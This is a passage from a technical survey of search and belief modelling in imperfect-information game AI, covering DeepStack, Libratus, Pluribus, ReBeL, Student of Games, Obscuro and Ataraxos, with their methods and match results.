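The case for DeepStack therefore depends on experiments. No one can calculate exact exploitability in a game this large, but a technique called *local best response* gives a lower bound. It uses the program's action probabilities to compute its exact range, then picks the best action on the assumption that nobody will bet again. Researchers measure the results in thousandths of a big blind (*mbb*) per hand. Local best response won more than 3,000 mbb per hand from each of three leading older programs, over four times the 750 mbb that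 a player would lose by folding every hand. Against DeepStack it lost at least 350 mbb per hand in every configuration, though a stronger attack might still find weaknesses.

In late 2016, 33 professional players from 17 countries played DeepStack over the internet. DeepStack won an average of 492 mbb per hand over 44,852 hands, and professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable margin. Moravčík and colleagues then corrected for luck using DeepStack's own estimates of what each hand was worth, which lowered the figure only slightly, to 486. Only 11 players completed the 3,000 hands asked of them. DeepStack beat all 11 by the corrected estimate, 10 of them by a statistically significant margin.

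In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), Brown and Sandholm point out that these professionals did not specialise in the two-player game, and that nobody had shown that DeepStack could beat the best earlier programs head to head. Both points are fair, though Brown and Sandholm had built Libratus, the rival program.

### Libratus's policy for a simplified game

DeepStack computes its policy during play, while Libratus starts with a blueprint, a policy for a simplified version of the whole game. The simplified game allows only certain bet sizes. It treats every hand separately in the first two betting rounds, but in the third it sorts 55 million possible combinations of private and face-up cards into 2.5 million groups, and in the fourth it sorts 2.4 billion combinations into 1.25 million groups.

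Libratus computes the blueprint with a form of CFR that samples hands instead of visiting every position. Later in the run, it usually skips actions that have done very badly so far, which makes the computation about three times as fast.

Libratus then follows the blueprint for the first two betting rounds, where the blueprint is detailed. From the third round on, it uses the blueprint mainly to estimate what each hand is worth, and computes a finer policy during play that treats every hand separately. Solving in real time from the start would have been better in principle, but *Depth limited solving for imperfect information games* notes that this required too much computation for Libratus in the first half of the game.

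### How Libratus weighs the opponent's hands

When Libratus first reaches the third betting round, it uses unsafe solving, with ranges computed from the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm chose unsafe solving here partly because it needs less precomputed information. For the rest of the hand, Libratus uses a gadget game like DeepStack's. This gadget game deals the opponent a random hand, deals Libratus a hand according to its own policy so far, and lets the opponent play on or take a payoff based on the blueprint.

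The basic gadget game's weakness here is that it guarantees only that the new policy is no worse than the blueprint. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example in which the opponent secretly chooses heads or tails and the player tries to match the choice. The player earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, but can also forfeit and lose 1, which is always worse than guessing. If the blueprint forfeits half the time and otherwise chooses heads, it is still a valid solution to the gadget game, because it lets the opponent earn no more than before.

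One remedy is the *max-margin* method, which chooses the policy that maximizes the smallest reduction in the opponent's value across all the opponent's hands. In this example, the resulting policy no longer forfeits and chooses heads three quarters of the time. This is a great improvement, although the equilibrium is to choose heads half the time.

Libratus adds two changes. The first is to use realistic estimates of the opponent's values, where earlier methods used upper bounds, which are safe but make the program too cautious. Brown and Sandholm found in their earlier paper that a crude policy can still produce good estimates. In one test game, the first player loses 37 mbb per hand under perfect play. They solved a simplified version 0.02% of the size of the full game, which gave that player a policy that could lose 112 mbb per hand, but the estimated loss under perfect play was 35 mbb.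 They prove that if no estimate is off by more than Δ, max-margin solving with these estimates produces a policy whose exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest that new subgame policies could achieve.

The second change gives less weight to hands that a sensible opponent would not have brought this far. For example, the opponent should immediately fold a two and a seven of different suits, the worst starting hand in two-player hold'em. If the opponent plays it anyway, Libratus adds the amount lost by that mistake to the payoff for terminating in the gadget game. An opponent with this hand is then more likely to terminate, so the solver can concentrate on more plausible hands. Libratus can let the bad hand earn slightly more than before, provided that playing it remains a mistake. In theory, it has to divide this allowance among all the later positions where the opponent might benefit,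 but ignoring that requirement usually gave better results in Brown and Sandholm's tests.

Their earlier paper measured how much such changes help in smaller poker games. The last row also includes a method that treats each estimated value as uncertain, so the solver doesn't give up a large gain against one hand to avoid a tiny loss against another.

| Method | Exploitability with two betting rounds (mbb per hand) | Exploitability with three betting rounds (mbb per hand) |
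|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 41 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 397 | 79 |
| Basic safe re-solving | 23 | 252 |
| Safe re-solving with estimates and allowances for mistakes | 10 | 73 |

Basic re-solving was safe but far less effective than unsafe solving in the three-round game. Brown and Sandholm say this is why nobody had used safe methods in practice before. With the improvements, the safe method did better than unsafe solving in both games.

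Kubíček and colleagues later showed that a gadget game usually has infinitely many equilibria, which are equally good in the gadget game but can differ greatly in quality in the full game. They choose among them by making the opponent take every option in the gadget with at least a small probability, so that the solver cannot neglect hands with which the opponent would otherwise always terminate. This cut exploitability by more than half in some of their experiments. They also disproved the common belief that max-margin is always better than the original gadget. DeepStack uses a version of the original, which Moravčík and colleagues chose because it did better in early tests.

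### Bets that are not in the blueprint

Earlier programs rounded an unfamiliar bet to the nearest size in their simplified game. That does little harm when a bet of $101 becomes $100, but the right response to $150 can differ greatly from the right response to $100 or $200. Moravčík and colleagues tested a program that distinguished every hand but had only one bet size besides all-in. Local best response lost to this program when limited to the same bets, but won 2,403 mbb per hand when it could use other sizes.

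From the third betting round on, Libratus instead solves a new subgame that includes the exact bet. For each hand the opponent could hold, the payoff for terminating is the value of the best action that the blueprint included. As with DeepStack, the opponent then gains nothing by choosing an unusual bet. Libratus repeats this after every later bet, which Brown and Sandholm call *nested subgame solving*. In a test game where the opponent could use one bet size missing from the program's simplified game, rounding left the program exploitable by 1,465 mbb per hand, and nested safe solving reduced this to 119. Libratus also randomly changes its own bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand, so its opponents must respond to unusual bets too.

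In the first two betting rounds, Libratus still rounds bets to sizes in its blueprint, and good players can look for sizes that it rounds badly. So each night during its match against professionals, it reviewed the first-round bets, picked three sizes that its opponents used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint, and computed responses to them. If the computation had converged well enough by morning, Libratus added the new responses to the blueprint. It used the humans' choices mainly to find gaps in the blueprint. The new responses were approximate equilibrium play, so for the most part they would work against anyone.

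In January 2017, four professionals who specialised in two-player no-limit hold'em played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days for shares of a $200,000 prize. Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand and beat each of them individually. Its margin was smaller than DeepStack's, but its opponents were stronger, so the two figures don't show which program was better.

A separate test gives a rough idea of how much the real-time solving contributed. Against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program, Libratus lost by 8 mbb per hand when it used only its blueprint, a difference too small to be significant. With nested subgame solving, it won by 63 mbb per hand.

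### What each program stores about the opponent's hand

| | DeepStack | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Main information kept about the opponent | A counterfactual value for each possible hand | A blueprint for both players, refined during the hand |
| Opponent's range | An estimate reused only at the first action of a betting round | Computed from the blueprint on first reaching the third betting round |
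| Own range | Stored and updated with Bayes' rule | Computed from its own policy |
| Response to an unfamiliar bet | Re-solves from the new pot, with the same stored values | Rounds it in the first two betting rounds, then solves a new subgame |

In the middle of a hand, DeepStack's list of values doesn't include the probability that the opponent holds two aces. Re-solving would produce a range, but one built mainly from the hands that could do well against DeepStack's policy. Libratus could calculate the probability from its blueprint with Bayes' rule, and the result would be correct for an opponent who had followed the blueprint. Neither result would be an estimate of how this particular opponent tends to play.

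## Beliefs of an outside observer: Pluribus, ReBeL and Student of Games

Between decisions, DeepStack stores a range for itself but only a list of values for its opponent. Pluribus, a six-player poker program, keeps a range for every player, including itself. Two later programs, ReBeL and Student of Games, train neural networks by self-play on ranges of this kind. In all three, the ranges represent the beliefs of an outside observer who sees the bets and face-up cards and knows the players' policies, but sees no private cards.

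### The public belief state

Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, define a public belief state as a pair

$$\beta = (s_{\text{pub}},\, r)$$

where *s*<sub>pub</sub> is the public state and *r* contains one probability distribution for each player, over the information sets that player might be in. In poker, a player's possible information sets at a given public state differ only in the private cards, so *r* is simply a range for each player.

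*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with dice. Two players each roll two dice, show one and hide the other. Each player has six possibilities to consider, one for each face of the opponent's hidden die, while an outside observer has 36, one for each combination of the two hidden dice. The public belief state needs only twelve probabilities because it describes each hidden die separately, with six probabilities for each.

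With cards there is a complication, because a card in one player's hand cannot be in another's. Leduc hold'em, a small poker game that researchers use for testing, has a six-card deck with two each of J, Q and K, and each player gets one private card. Suppose the first player's policy is to bet always with K and half the time with Q or J. After a bet, the belief about the first player's card depends on who holds it:

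| Who holds the belief | K | Q | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Second player, holding K | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Second player, holding Q | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |

A second player with a K knows that only one other K remains, which makes it less likely that the bettor has one. In general, a player's private belief follows from the opponent's range:

$$P(h_{\text{opp}} \mid h_{\text{own}}, s_{\text{pub}}) \;\propto\; c(h_{\text{own}}, h_{\text{opp}})\; r_{\text{opp}}(h_{\text{opp}})$$

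Here *c* is the probability that the dealer deals this pair of hands, which is zero if they share a card.

The private belief is more accurate than the public one, but it is not enough for planning, because the bettor doesn't know the second player's card. The public belief state contains what the second player needs to work out the bettor's choices, and it is the same for everyone who knows the policies, whatever cards they hold.

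### Pluribus

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit hold'em. Like Brown and Sandholm's earlier program Libratus, it starts with a blueprint computed by self-play with a form of CFR. This took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. Pluribus follows the blueprint in most of the first betting round and always searches for a finer policy during play from the second round on.

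At the start of a hand, each of the six ranges gives every pair of private cards a probability of 1/1,326. When a betting round ends, Pluribus updates all six with Bayes' rule, assuming that every player follows the blueprint, or the result of its latest search if it has already searched during that hand. It works out what it would have done in each opponent's seat with each possible hand, and assumes that the opponent would have done the same. Six separate ranges require 7,956 numbers, whereas a list of every combination of six hands would have about 5 × 10¹⁸ entries.

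This is unsafe solving, with the risks that the coin game illustrated. Brown and Sandholm chose it because careful versions of it tend to win more in practice than safe methods. Pluribus also doesn't have to compute a policy for hands with zero probability. Good players fold most hands at their first opportunity in six-player poker, so ignoring those hands makes the search about four times as fast.

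Pluribus reduces the risk by starting each search at the beginning of the current betting round rather than at its latest decision. The search can then change the opponents' policies for bets they have already made in that round, and only the ranges from earlier rounds are fixed.

Like DeepStack, Pluribus computes what it would do with every hand it could hold, and only then looks up the action for its real cards. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that opponents would learn to fold to a player who bet only with the best possible hand.

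Even the range that Pluribus computes for itself is slightly wrong. Pluribus updates the ranges with CFR's average policy, but it plays the policy from the final round of the computation, because the average still contains traces of bad actions from early rounds. An observer who used Pluribus's own range would therefore be assuming a policy that Pluribus doesn't quite follow.

### Four policies for the rest of the hand

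When more than two players are still in the hand, Pluribus cannot always search to the end, so it must estimate the value of the positions where the search stops. A single fixed estimate is not good enough. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who assumes the opponent will always choose each throw a third of the time will rate "always rock" as highly as any other policy, even though the opponent could switch to paper.

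DeepStack avoids this problem with a value network that takes both ranges as input. Brown and Sandholm thought this would take too much computation for six players, because training such a network requires solving a huge number of situations with different ranges. In Pluribus, when the search reaches its limit, each player still in the hand instead chooses among four policies for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint. Each of the other three multiplies the blueprint's probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five and then rescales. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the fold-biased policy folds 56% of the time, calls 28% and raises 17%.

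CFR treats the choice of continuation policy as one more action in the game. A player must choose the same way in all positions they cannot tell apart, and may choose at random. If Pluribus's policy were too predictable, the simulated opponents would switch to whichever of the four continuation policies exploited it best, so the search settles on a more balanced policy. In an earlier two-player program, only the opponent could choose. This gave the opponent too much power and made the program play too defensively, so in Pluribus the searching player chooses as well.

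### How well Pluribus played

In Brown and Sandholm's first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. Pluribus won an average of 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the second, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won an average of 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15. Both figures include a correction for luck that makes the variance about nine times smaller.

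One-tailed tests of whether Pluribus was winning gave *p*-values of 0.028 and 0.014. A two-tailed test would double the first to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that Pluribus was the stronger player, but its margin is very uncertain. The experiments measured how well Pluribus played with its ranges, but not how closely those ranges matched the hands people really held.

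### Why equilibrium play guarantees less with six players

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average if the players take turns in each seat. This holds whichever equilibrium each player has computed, because any equilibrium policy for one side is in equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other.

With more than two players, strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Suppose two of three players have computed the equilibrium with stands at 0°, 120° and 240°, and take the spots at 0° and 240°. The third has computed the one at 60°, 180° and 300°, and picks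 180°. Each player has followed an equilibrium, but the gaps between them are 180°, 60° and 120°, so their choices together are not an equilibrium.

An equilibrium also guarantees only that no player can gain by deviating alone, and with five opponents, more than one may deviate. CFR may not reach an equilibrium in games with more than two players, but it still guarantees that a player's average regret shrinks toward zero, and it eliminates actions that are always worse than some alternative. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong human players rather than to approximate an equilibrium.

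The same difficulty affects the ranges. In a two-player hand, a correct range at the start of a search is enough to compute an optimal policy for the rest of the hand. With more than two players left, this works only if they all play the same solution from then on.

### ReBeL

ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning) returns to two-player games. The program AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by combining search with self-play, and Brown and colleagues wanted to use that combination for poker. AlphaZero requires every position to have a definite value, but in poker the value of a hand depends on the players' ranges.

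They explain their solution with a simple card game. Each player receives one private card from a deck of 52, and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, the players cannot see even their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, the player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an action at random, using the probabilities for the player's real card. Everyone can then update the ranges with Bayes' rule. Neither player knows anything the other doesn't, so the modified game has no private information. If the players in the original game know each other's policies, the two games are strategically identical.

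A position in the modified game is a public belief state, which consists of 104 probabilities and the public actions so far. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each action with each card. Each public belief state has a single value under equilibrium play, as a chess position does. But there are far too many possible moves to search one by one as a chess program would. ReBeL therefore uses CFR to search the original game, and uses public belief states only where the search starts and stops.

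Training works as follows:

1. From the current public belief state, ReBeL builds a game tree that extends a limited number of moves ahead.
2. It runs CFR on this tree. In every iteration, the current policies determine the ranges where the search stops, and a value network estimates what each hand is worth given those ranges.
3. The average value of each hand at the start of the tree becomes a training example for the value network. The average policies can also be used to train a policy network, which gives later searches a better starting point.
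4. ReBeL picks one of the CFR iterations at random, plays to the edge of the tree with that iteration's policies, and repeats the process from there until the game ends. One player sometimes acts at random, to produce a greater variety of situations.

Because of the random choice in step 4, the value network trains on the ranges that all of CFR's policies produce, including the strange early ones. DeepStack instead trained on randomly generated ranges, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones. In a shortened form of hold'em, they found that a network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful, while self-play produced a policy about as good as 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. DeepStack did succeed with random ranges, but its designers used their knowledge of poker to choose which ones to generate.

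In a real match, ReBeL has no access to the opponent's policy, so it can't compute the true public belief state. Brown and colleagues use a version of rock-paper-scissors to show what can go wrong. In their version, any win or loss involving scissors counts double, and in equilibrium each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Suppose CFR finds a policy for the first player with 40.01% rock and 39.99% paper. If the second player treats that policy as certain, "always paper" is among the best replies, with an expected gain of 0.0001 points. A first player who expected paper would play scissors and win two points every time.

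DeepStack prevents such mistakes with a gadget game. ReBeL instead picks a random CFR iteration and assumes that both players have followed that iteration's policies. Its policy in a given game may then be "always rock", but this does no harm if it happens in 40% of games, since an opponent cannot predict which policy will come up. Brown and colleagues prove that the resulting play approximates an equilibrium, given an accurate value network. This guarantee applies only to the average over many random choices. ReBeL's belief about the opponent's cards is partly random and may be quite wrong in any single hand.

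ReBeL played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals who faced Libratus. It won by 165 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 69. Libratus had beaten Kim by 29, with a standard error of 78, so the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance.

### Student of Games

Schmid and colleagues wanted a single algorithm for games with and without hidden information. Their program, Student of Games, has a network that takes a public belief state and outputs a value for every possible hand and a suggested policy.

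Student of Games starts its search with a small tree and alternates between running CFR on the tree and adding new positions. To decide where to add them, it draws a hand from the ranges and simulates play, choosing actions partly from CFR's policy and partly from the network's suggestions. It adds one promising move at a time in chess and Go, but adds all available moves in games with hidden information, because a good policy there may need to mix several. During play, it uses a gadget game like DeepStack's. According to Schmid and colleagues, ReBeL's guarantee requires the same search algorithm in matches as in training, while Student of Games can search for longer in a match.

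Learning values as a function of beliefs is difficult in a way that chess isn't, because a tiny change in beliefs can reverse the values. Suppose one player hides a coin and the other guesses which side is up, for a stake of 1. If the probability of heads is 50.1%, the best reply is always to guess heads, so the hider loses 1 with heads and wins 1 with tails. At 49.9%, the best reply is always to guess tails, and both values change sign. No network can learn this jump precisely. But a network that outputs 0 for both sides gives the correct values against a guesser who picks at random, and random guessing wins only 0.002 less on average than the best reply. Schmid and colleagues therefore count a value network as accurate if its values match some nearly optimal policy, and they base their proof on this weaker requirement.

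Besides chess, Go and poker, Student of Games plays Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive, Mr. X, around a map of London with 199 locations. The detectives see whether Mr. X takes a taxi, a bus or the underground, but see his location only in certain rounds. His location changes during play, so a belief update also has to move probability around the map. Suppose Mr. X is equally likely to be at A or B. At A, his assumed policy is to take a bus to C half the time and a taxi otherwise. At B, it is always to take a bus, to C or D with equal probability. If he takes a bus, the three possible journeys (A to C, B to C and B to D) are equally likely, so the probability is 2/3 for C and 1/3 for D.

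| Game | Probabilities in the network's input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | None needed | Slightly better than Stockfish 8 on four processor threads with one second per move; weaker than AlphaZero |
| Go | None needed | Far stronger than the program Pachi; won 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero |
| Two-player no-limit hold'em | 2,652 (1,326 for each player) | Beat the program Slumbot by 7 mbb per hand |
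| Scotland Yard | 200 (199 for Mr. X and one for the detectives) | Won 55% of games against PimBot, the best earlier program |

PimBot, which samples possible locations for Mr. X, ran 10 million search simulations per move, while Student of Games ran 400. The other results suggest that Student of Games gives up some playing strength to be general. AlphaZero was much stronger at Go, and ReBeL beat Slumbot by a larger margin, 45 mbb per hand.

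### When an opponent does something unexpected

All these ranges depend on an assumed policy, and Bayes' rule gives unreliable results when that policy almost never takes the action the opponent just took. Suppose the computed policy makes a certain raise once in 10,000 times with aces and four times in 10,000 with a weak hand. If the two hands were considered equally likely before the raise, the weak hand is considered four times as likely as aces after it. But such small probabilities may just be left over from CFR's early iterations, in which case they don't indicate why a person would raise.

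A probability of exactly zero is worse, because no later evidence can restore the hand to the range. Bayes' rule multiplies the hand's old probability by the probability that the policy would take the observed action with that hand, and zero times anything is zero. If the policy would never raise with any hand, the rule is undefined after a raise.

Brown and Sandholm describe how a new search can conflict with an action Pluribus has already taken. Suppose two actions, A and B, are equally good. The first search always selects A, so Pluribus chooses A. An opponent then bets an amount that the search didn't include, and Pluribus adds this bet and searches again from the start of the round. The new search might always select B. The real situation, which follows A, would then have zero probability, and Pluribus's policy from there on could be nonsensical. To prevent this, Pluribus fixes the probabilities,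 for its real hand only, of the actions it has already taken in the round.

The second search also helps with the opponent's unexpected bet. It starts from the beginning of the round, so it can work out which hands the opponent would sensibly bet that way. Student of Games instead protects itself with a gadget game, which takes half of the opponent's range from the previous search and the other half from hands that would do well against its current policy. Those hands can include ones that the previous search ruled out.

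### The cost of listing every possibility

The networks in ReBeL and Student of Games need one input and one output for every hand that each player could hold, and CFR has to update the policy for each of those hands in every iteration. This is manageable with 1,326 hands. Omaha, a form of poker with four private cards, has 270,725 possible hands, about 200 times as many. In Stratego, the list of possible arrangements of a player's hidden pieces would be too long for any computer to store.

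Kubíček and Lisý point out that the number of information sets in a public state can also grow exponentially with the length of the game. Brown and colleagues mention Recon Chess, in which players cannot see the opponent's moves and share very little public information, as a game where ReBeL is impractical. Kubíček and Lisý's program, LAMIR, learns to sort the information sets into a limited number of groups and then searches as if each group were a single hand. They tested it in games where more than 10¹⁸ positions could be consistent with the public information. LAMIR won up to 80% of games against a policy trained through self-play to act without search. Grouping shortens the list but prevents the search from distinguishing between hands in the same group.

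Another way to avoid the full list, suggested by Schmid and colleagues, is to train a model to generate plausible hidden positions and search only a sample of them.

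## Sampling hidden positions when there are too many to list

A search that samples hidden positions needs only a few hundred at a time, however many are possible, because the error in an average depends on the sample size. If a position's value ranges from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), the average over *n* independent samples has a standard error of at most 1/√*n*. With 1,000 samples, that limit is about 0.03, whether there are 1,326 possible positions or 10³³.

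Drawing the samples is the hard part. Each must agree with everything the player has seen, and likely positions should come up more often than unlikely ones. Obscuro, which plays a form of chess with hidden pieces, still lists every possible position and picks some at random. Stratego has too many possible positions to list, so Ataraxos uses a neural network to generate samples.

### How Obscuro samples chess positions

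In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to. There is no check, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, the first program to play this game better than any human.

The number of positions a player has to consider can rise from hundreds to millions within a few moves and then fall again. Over 1,000 games, Obscuro's list averaged 17,264 positions, which is short enough to store but too long to search in any depth. On each turn, Obscuro does the following:

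1. It lists every position consistent with what it has seen.
2. It takes the game tree from its previous search and removes the parts that no longer matter.
3. If the tree contains fewer than 256 of the listed positions, it adds others from the list at random, each with the same chance.
4. It runs a form of CFR on the tree while extending it, much as Student of Games does. The chess engine Stockfish scores each new position as if both players could see the whole board.
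5. It chooses among at most three of the moves that the resulting policy favours.

A random sample of 256 positions from a list of 17,264 has about a 1.5% chance of including the real one, so Obscuro depends on finding moves that work across many similar positions.

Sampling evenly also ignores the evidence in the opponent's moves. A position in which the opponent has pointlessly given away a rook is as likely to enter the sample as a sensible one. Obscuro partly corrects for this with a gadget game like DeepStack's, which lets the opponent decline positions that would be bad for them. Half of the gadget's starting weight is spread evenly, and the other half follows the policy that the previous search computed for the opponent. This mix helped slightly, with Obscuro scoring 53.3% over 10,000 games against a version that used only even weights.

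In the newly added positions, Obscuro assumes the opponent can see the whole board. This is pessimistic, because nothing Obscuro has hidden so far would fool such an opponent.

### Cutting short the chain of what players know

Poker programs search every position consistent with the public state, because the opponent doesn't know which hand the program holds. The equivalent in Fog of War chess is the *common-knowledge set*. It includes every position consistent with what Obscuro has observed. For each of these, it also includes every position consistent with what the opponent would have observed, even those that Obscuro can rule out. For each of those, it includes every position consistent with what Obscuro would have observed, and so on.

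These chains can be long. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions, each after only two moves by each player, that look completely different but are connected by a chain of nine steps. The common-knowledge sets can also be enormous. If all the pawns are locked together in the middle of the board and each side shuffles its other pieces on the three rows behind them, each side's pieces can be arranged in about 2 × 10⁹ ways. A player who sees none of the enemy's pieces has that many positions to consider, but the common-knowledge set includes every combination of the two sides' arrangements, about 4 × 10¹⁸. In two-player hold'em, the common-knowledge set never exceeds about 1.6 million pairs of hands.

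Obscuro keeps only the start of the chain: the positions it considers possible, and those the opponent might then consider possible. It needs the second group to bluff. In one game, White's bishop captured on a square where Black could take it. Black couldn't see the white queen, which could have recaptured from its starting square. White knew the queen was elsewhere, but a search can find this bluff only if it includes the position Black was worried about, with the queen on its starting square.

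Cutting the chain short removes the guarantee that safe re-solving gives in poker. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that it can make a policy worse, and their evidence for it is experimental. Their 2021 program cut the chain at the same point but didn't let the search change its own policy in positions known not to be the real one. Obscuro, which allows this, scored 58.0% over 1,000 games against a copy of itself with the old restriction.

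Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the 2021 program. It also played 117 games against people of varying strength. Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 of these, for reasons such as lost connections and deliberate losses, and Obscuro won 97 of the other 100. Obscuro then ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor and won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked player. Part of its strength came from Stockfish's evaluations. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced them with a simple formula based on material and visible squares, Obscuro scored only 55.0% against the 2021 program.

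Obscuro doesn't model its opponent. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that using a model of the opponent's behaviour could produce better samples than uniform sampling, and that this would also help in larger games.

### A network that predicts Stratego pieces

Ataraxos chooses its samples using its own self-play policy as a model of the opponent. Sokota and colleagues train three networks. A *setup network* arranges the 40 pieces, a *move network* chooses moves and estimates each player's chances, and a *belief network* predicts the types of the opponent's hidden pieces. The setup and move networks learn first, through 163 million games of self-play. The trained networks then play more games against each other, and the belief network learns from every position in those games. Its input is what one player can see, and its target is the true identity of the other player's pieces, which the computer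 has a record of because it runs both sides.

Training adjusts the network to maximise the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true pieces. Suppose a player sees the same thing in 100 training positions, and a certain piece is a Bomb in 70 of them. The network's average score is highest if it gives Bomb a probability of 70%. With enough data and a large enough network, its predictions would therefore approach the posterior that Bayes' rule gives when the opponent is assumed to follow the self-play policy. The network never computes the sum of more than 10³³ terms, because self-play already produces each arrangement as often as the policy would. In practice, mid-game positions almost never repeat, so the network has to generalise from similar ones.

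The belief network is a *transformer*, the kind of network behind large language models. It predicts the pieces one after another, row by row, as a language model predicts words. If *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ are the types of the hidden pieces and *s* is what the player has seen, the probability of a complete arrangement is

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},\,s)$$

When the network predicts a piece's type during training, it receives the true types of the earlier pieces, a technique called *teacher forcing*. During a game, it receives the types it has sampled for those pieces instead.

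Suppose two squares hold hidden enemy pieces, one a Spy and the other a Bomb, and both arrangements are equally likely. A network that predicted each square separately would correctly give each a 50% chance of being the Spy. But if it then sampled the squares independently, it would produce two Spies a quarter of the time and two Bombs another quarter, so half of its boards would be impossible. A network that predicts in sequence picks Spy or Bomb for the first square with equal probability, then assigns the remaining piece to the second. Each square still has a 50% chance of being the Spy, but the network can avoid impossible boards.

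Predicting in sequence also helps avoid arrangements that are legal but unlikely. Ataraxos surrounds its Flag with Bombs in about two thirds of its own setups. Predicting each square separately could put the Flag in the left corner and the Bombs around the right one, even if each square's probabilities were accurate.

Sokota and colleagues designed many of the belief network's input features by hand. These include where each piece started, whether it has moved, which pieces it has threatened or fled from, and which attacks it passed up, along with the last 32 moves. For each square, the input also includes the probability of each piece type, calculated as if both players had arranged and moved their pieces at random. The move network receives the same features, so it has a crude explicit belief even without the belief network.

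### From sampled boards to a move

Before each move, Ataraxos runs a short search:

1. It divides 1,000 by the number of legal moves and samples about that many boards from the belief network. With 20 legal moves, this gives 50 boards.
2. It tries every legal move on every sampled board. After that move, the move network plays both sides for another 39 plies (single moves by either player).
3. It uses the move network to estimate the chances at the end of each of these *rollouts*, and averages the results for each legal move.
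4. It adjusts the move network's probabilities in favour of moves with higher averages, and draws its move at random from the adjusted policy.

Like GIB in bridge, Ataraxos averages over sampled positions, but it avoids strategy fusion because the move network in its rollouts receives only what the player to move would know.

The averages are noisy, however. With 50 boards, the standard error could in theory be as large as 0.14, although comparing all the moves on the same boards cancels some of the noise. It would also be a mistake to always play the move with the highest average, since good play in Stratego requires randomness. Ataraxos instead calculates

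$$\pi_{\text{new}}(m)\;\propto\;\left[e^{\hat q(m)}\,\rho(m)^{0.002}\,\pi(m)^{0.02}\right]^{1/0.022}$$

Here *q̂*(*m*) is the average value of move *m*, π(*m*) is the move network's probability for it, and ρ(*m*) is its probability under a policy that picks a random piece and then a random move for that piece. The last two factors hold the new policy close to the move network's and keep it from becoming too predictable.

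Suppose the move network gives two moves equal probability, and so does the random policy. If one move's average is 0.02 higher, which corresponds to a chance of winning one percentage point higher, the new odds are about 2.5 to 1 in its favour. A difference of 0.1 makes the odds about 94 to 1. Without the factor for the move network, even a difference of 0.02 would make the odds 22,000 to 1, and Ataraxos would nearly always play the top move. When that version was tested, its Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) fell to 1733, below the move network's 2095 without search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search was exploiting quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share.

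The formula has the same form as the updates that Ataraxos makes in training. The search amounts to one more step of self-play learning that applies only to the current decision. Sokota and colleagues call this approach *update equivalence*. The step can be larger than those in training because it cannot make the policy worse in other positions and because the rollouts give better estimates.

Longer rollouts and more of them both seem to help:

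| Boards sampled from | Rollouts | Plies per rollout | Seconds per move | Elo rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | – | 0.004 | 2095 (2091–2100) |
| Belief network | 200 | 10 | 0.26 | 2169 (2153–2186) |
| Belief network | 200 | 40 | 0.50 | 2189 (2164–2216) |
| Belief network | 1,000 | 10 | 0.46 | 2189 (2165–2215) |
| Belief network | 1,000 | 40 | 1.26 | 2218 (2177–2266) |
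| Random-play probabilities | 1,000 | 40 | 1.07 | 2148 (2108–2188) |

Most of the gain comes from searching at all. The intervals for the four searches that use the belief network overlap, so the exact benefit of extra rollouts or plies is uncertain.

Ataraxos used the largest of these searches in a 20-game match against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with the most Dutch national titles of any player. It won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer had three weeks and was paid for each win or draw. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the designers' archive of the games, he also knew that the program's strategy was fixed and could look for weaknesses from one game to the next. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

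Training used 16 H100 graphics processors for a week, plus four more for four days to train the belief network. This would have cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the self-play training cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's, an earlier Stratego program that computes no explicit beliefs.

### How accurate the belief network is

Sokota and colleagues do not report how often the Stratego belief network is right about a piece, or how much probability it gives to the true arrangement. For their *dou dizhu* program, they plot the share of hidden cards that the belief network assigns to the correct player during training. The evidence for Stratego is indirect. In the last two rows of the table, Ataraxos is rated 70 points higher when it samples boards from the belief network than when it uses the probabilities for random play.

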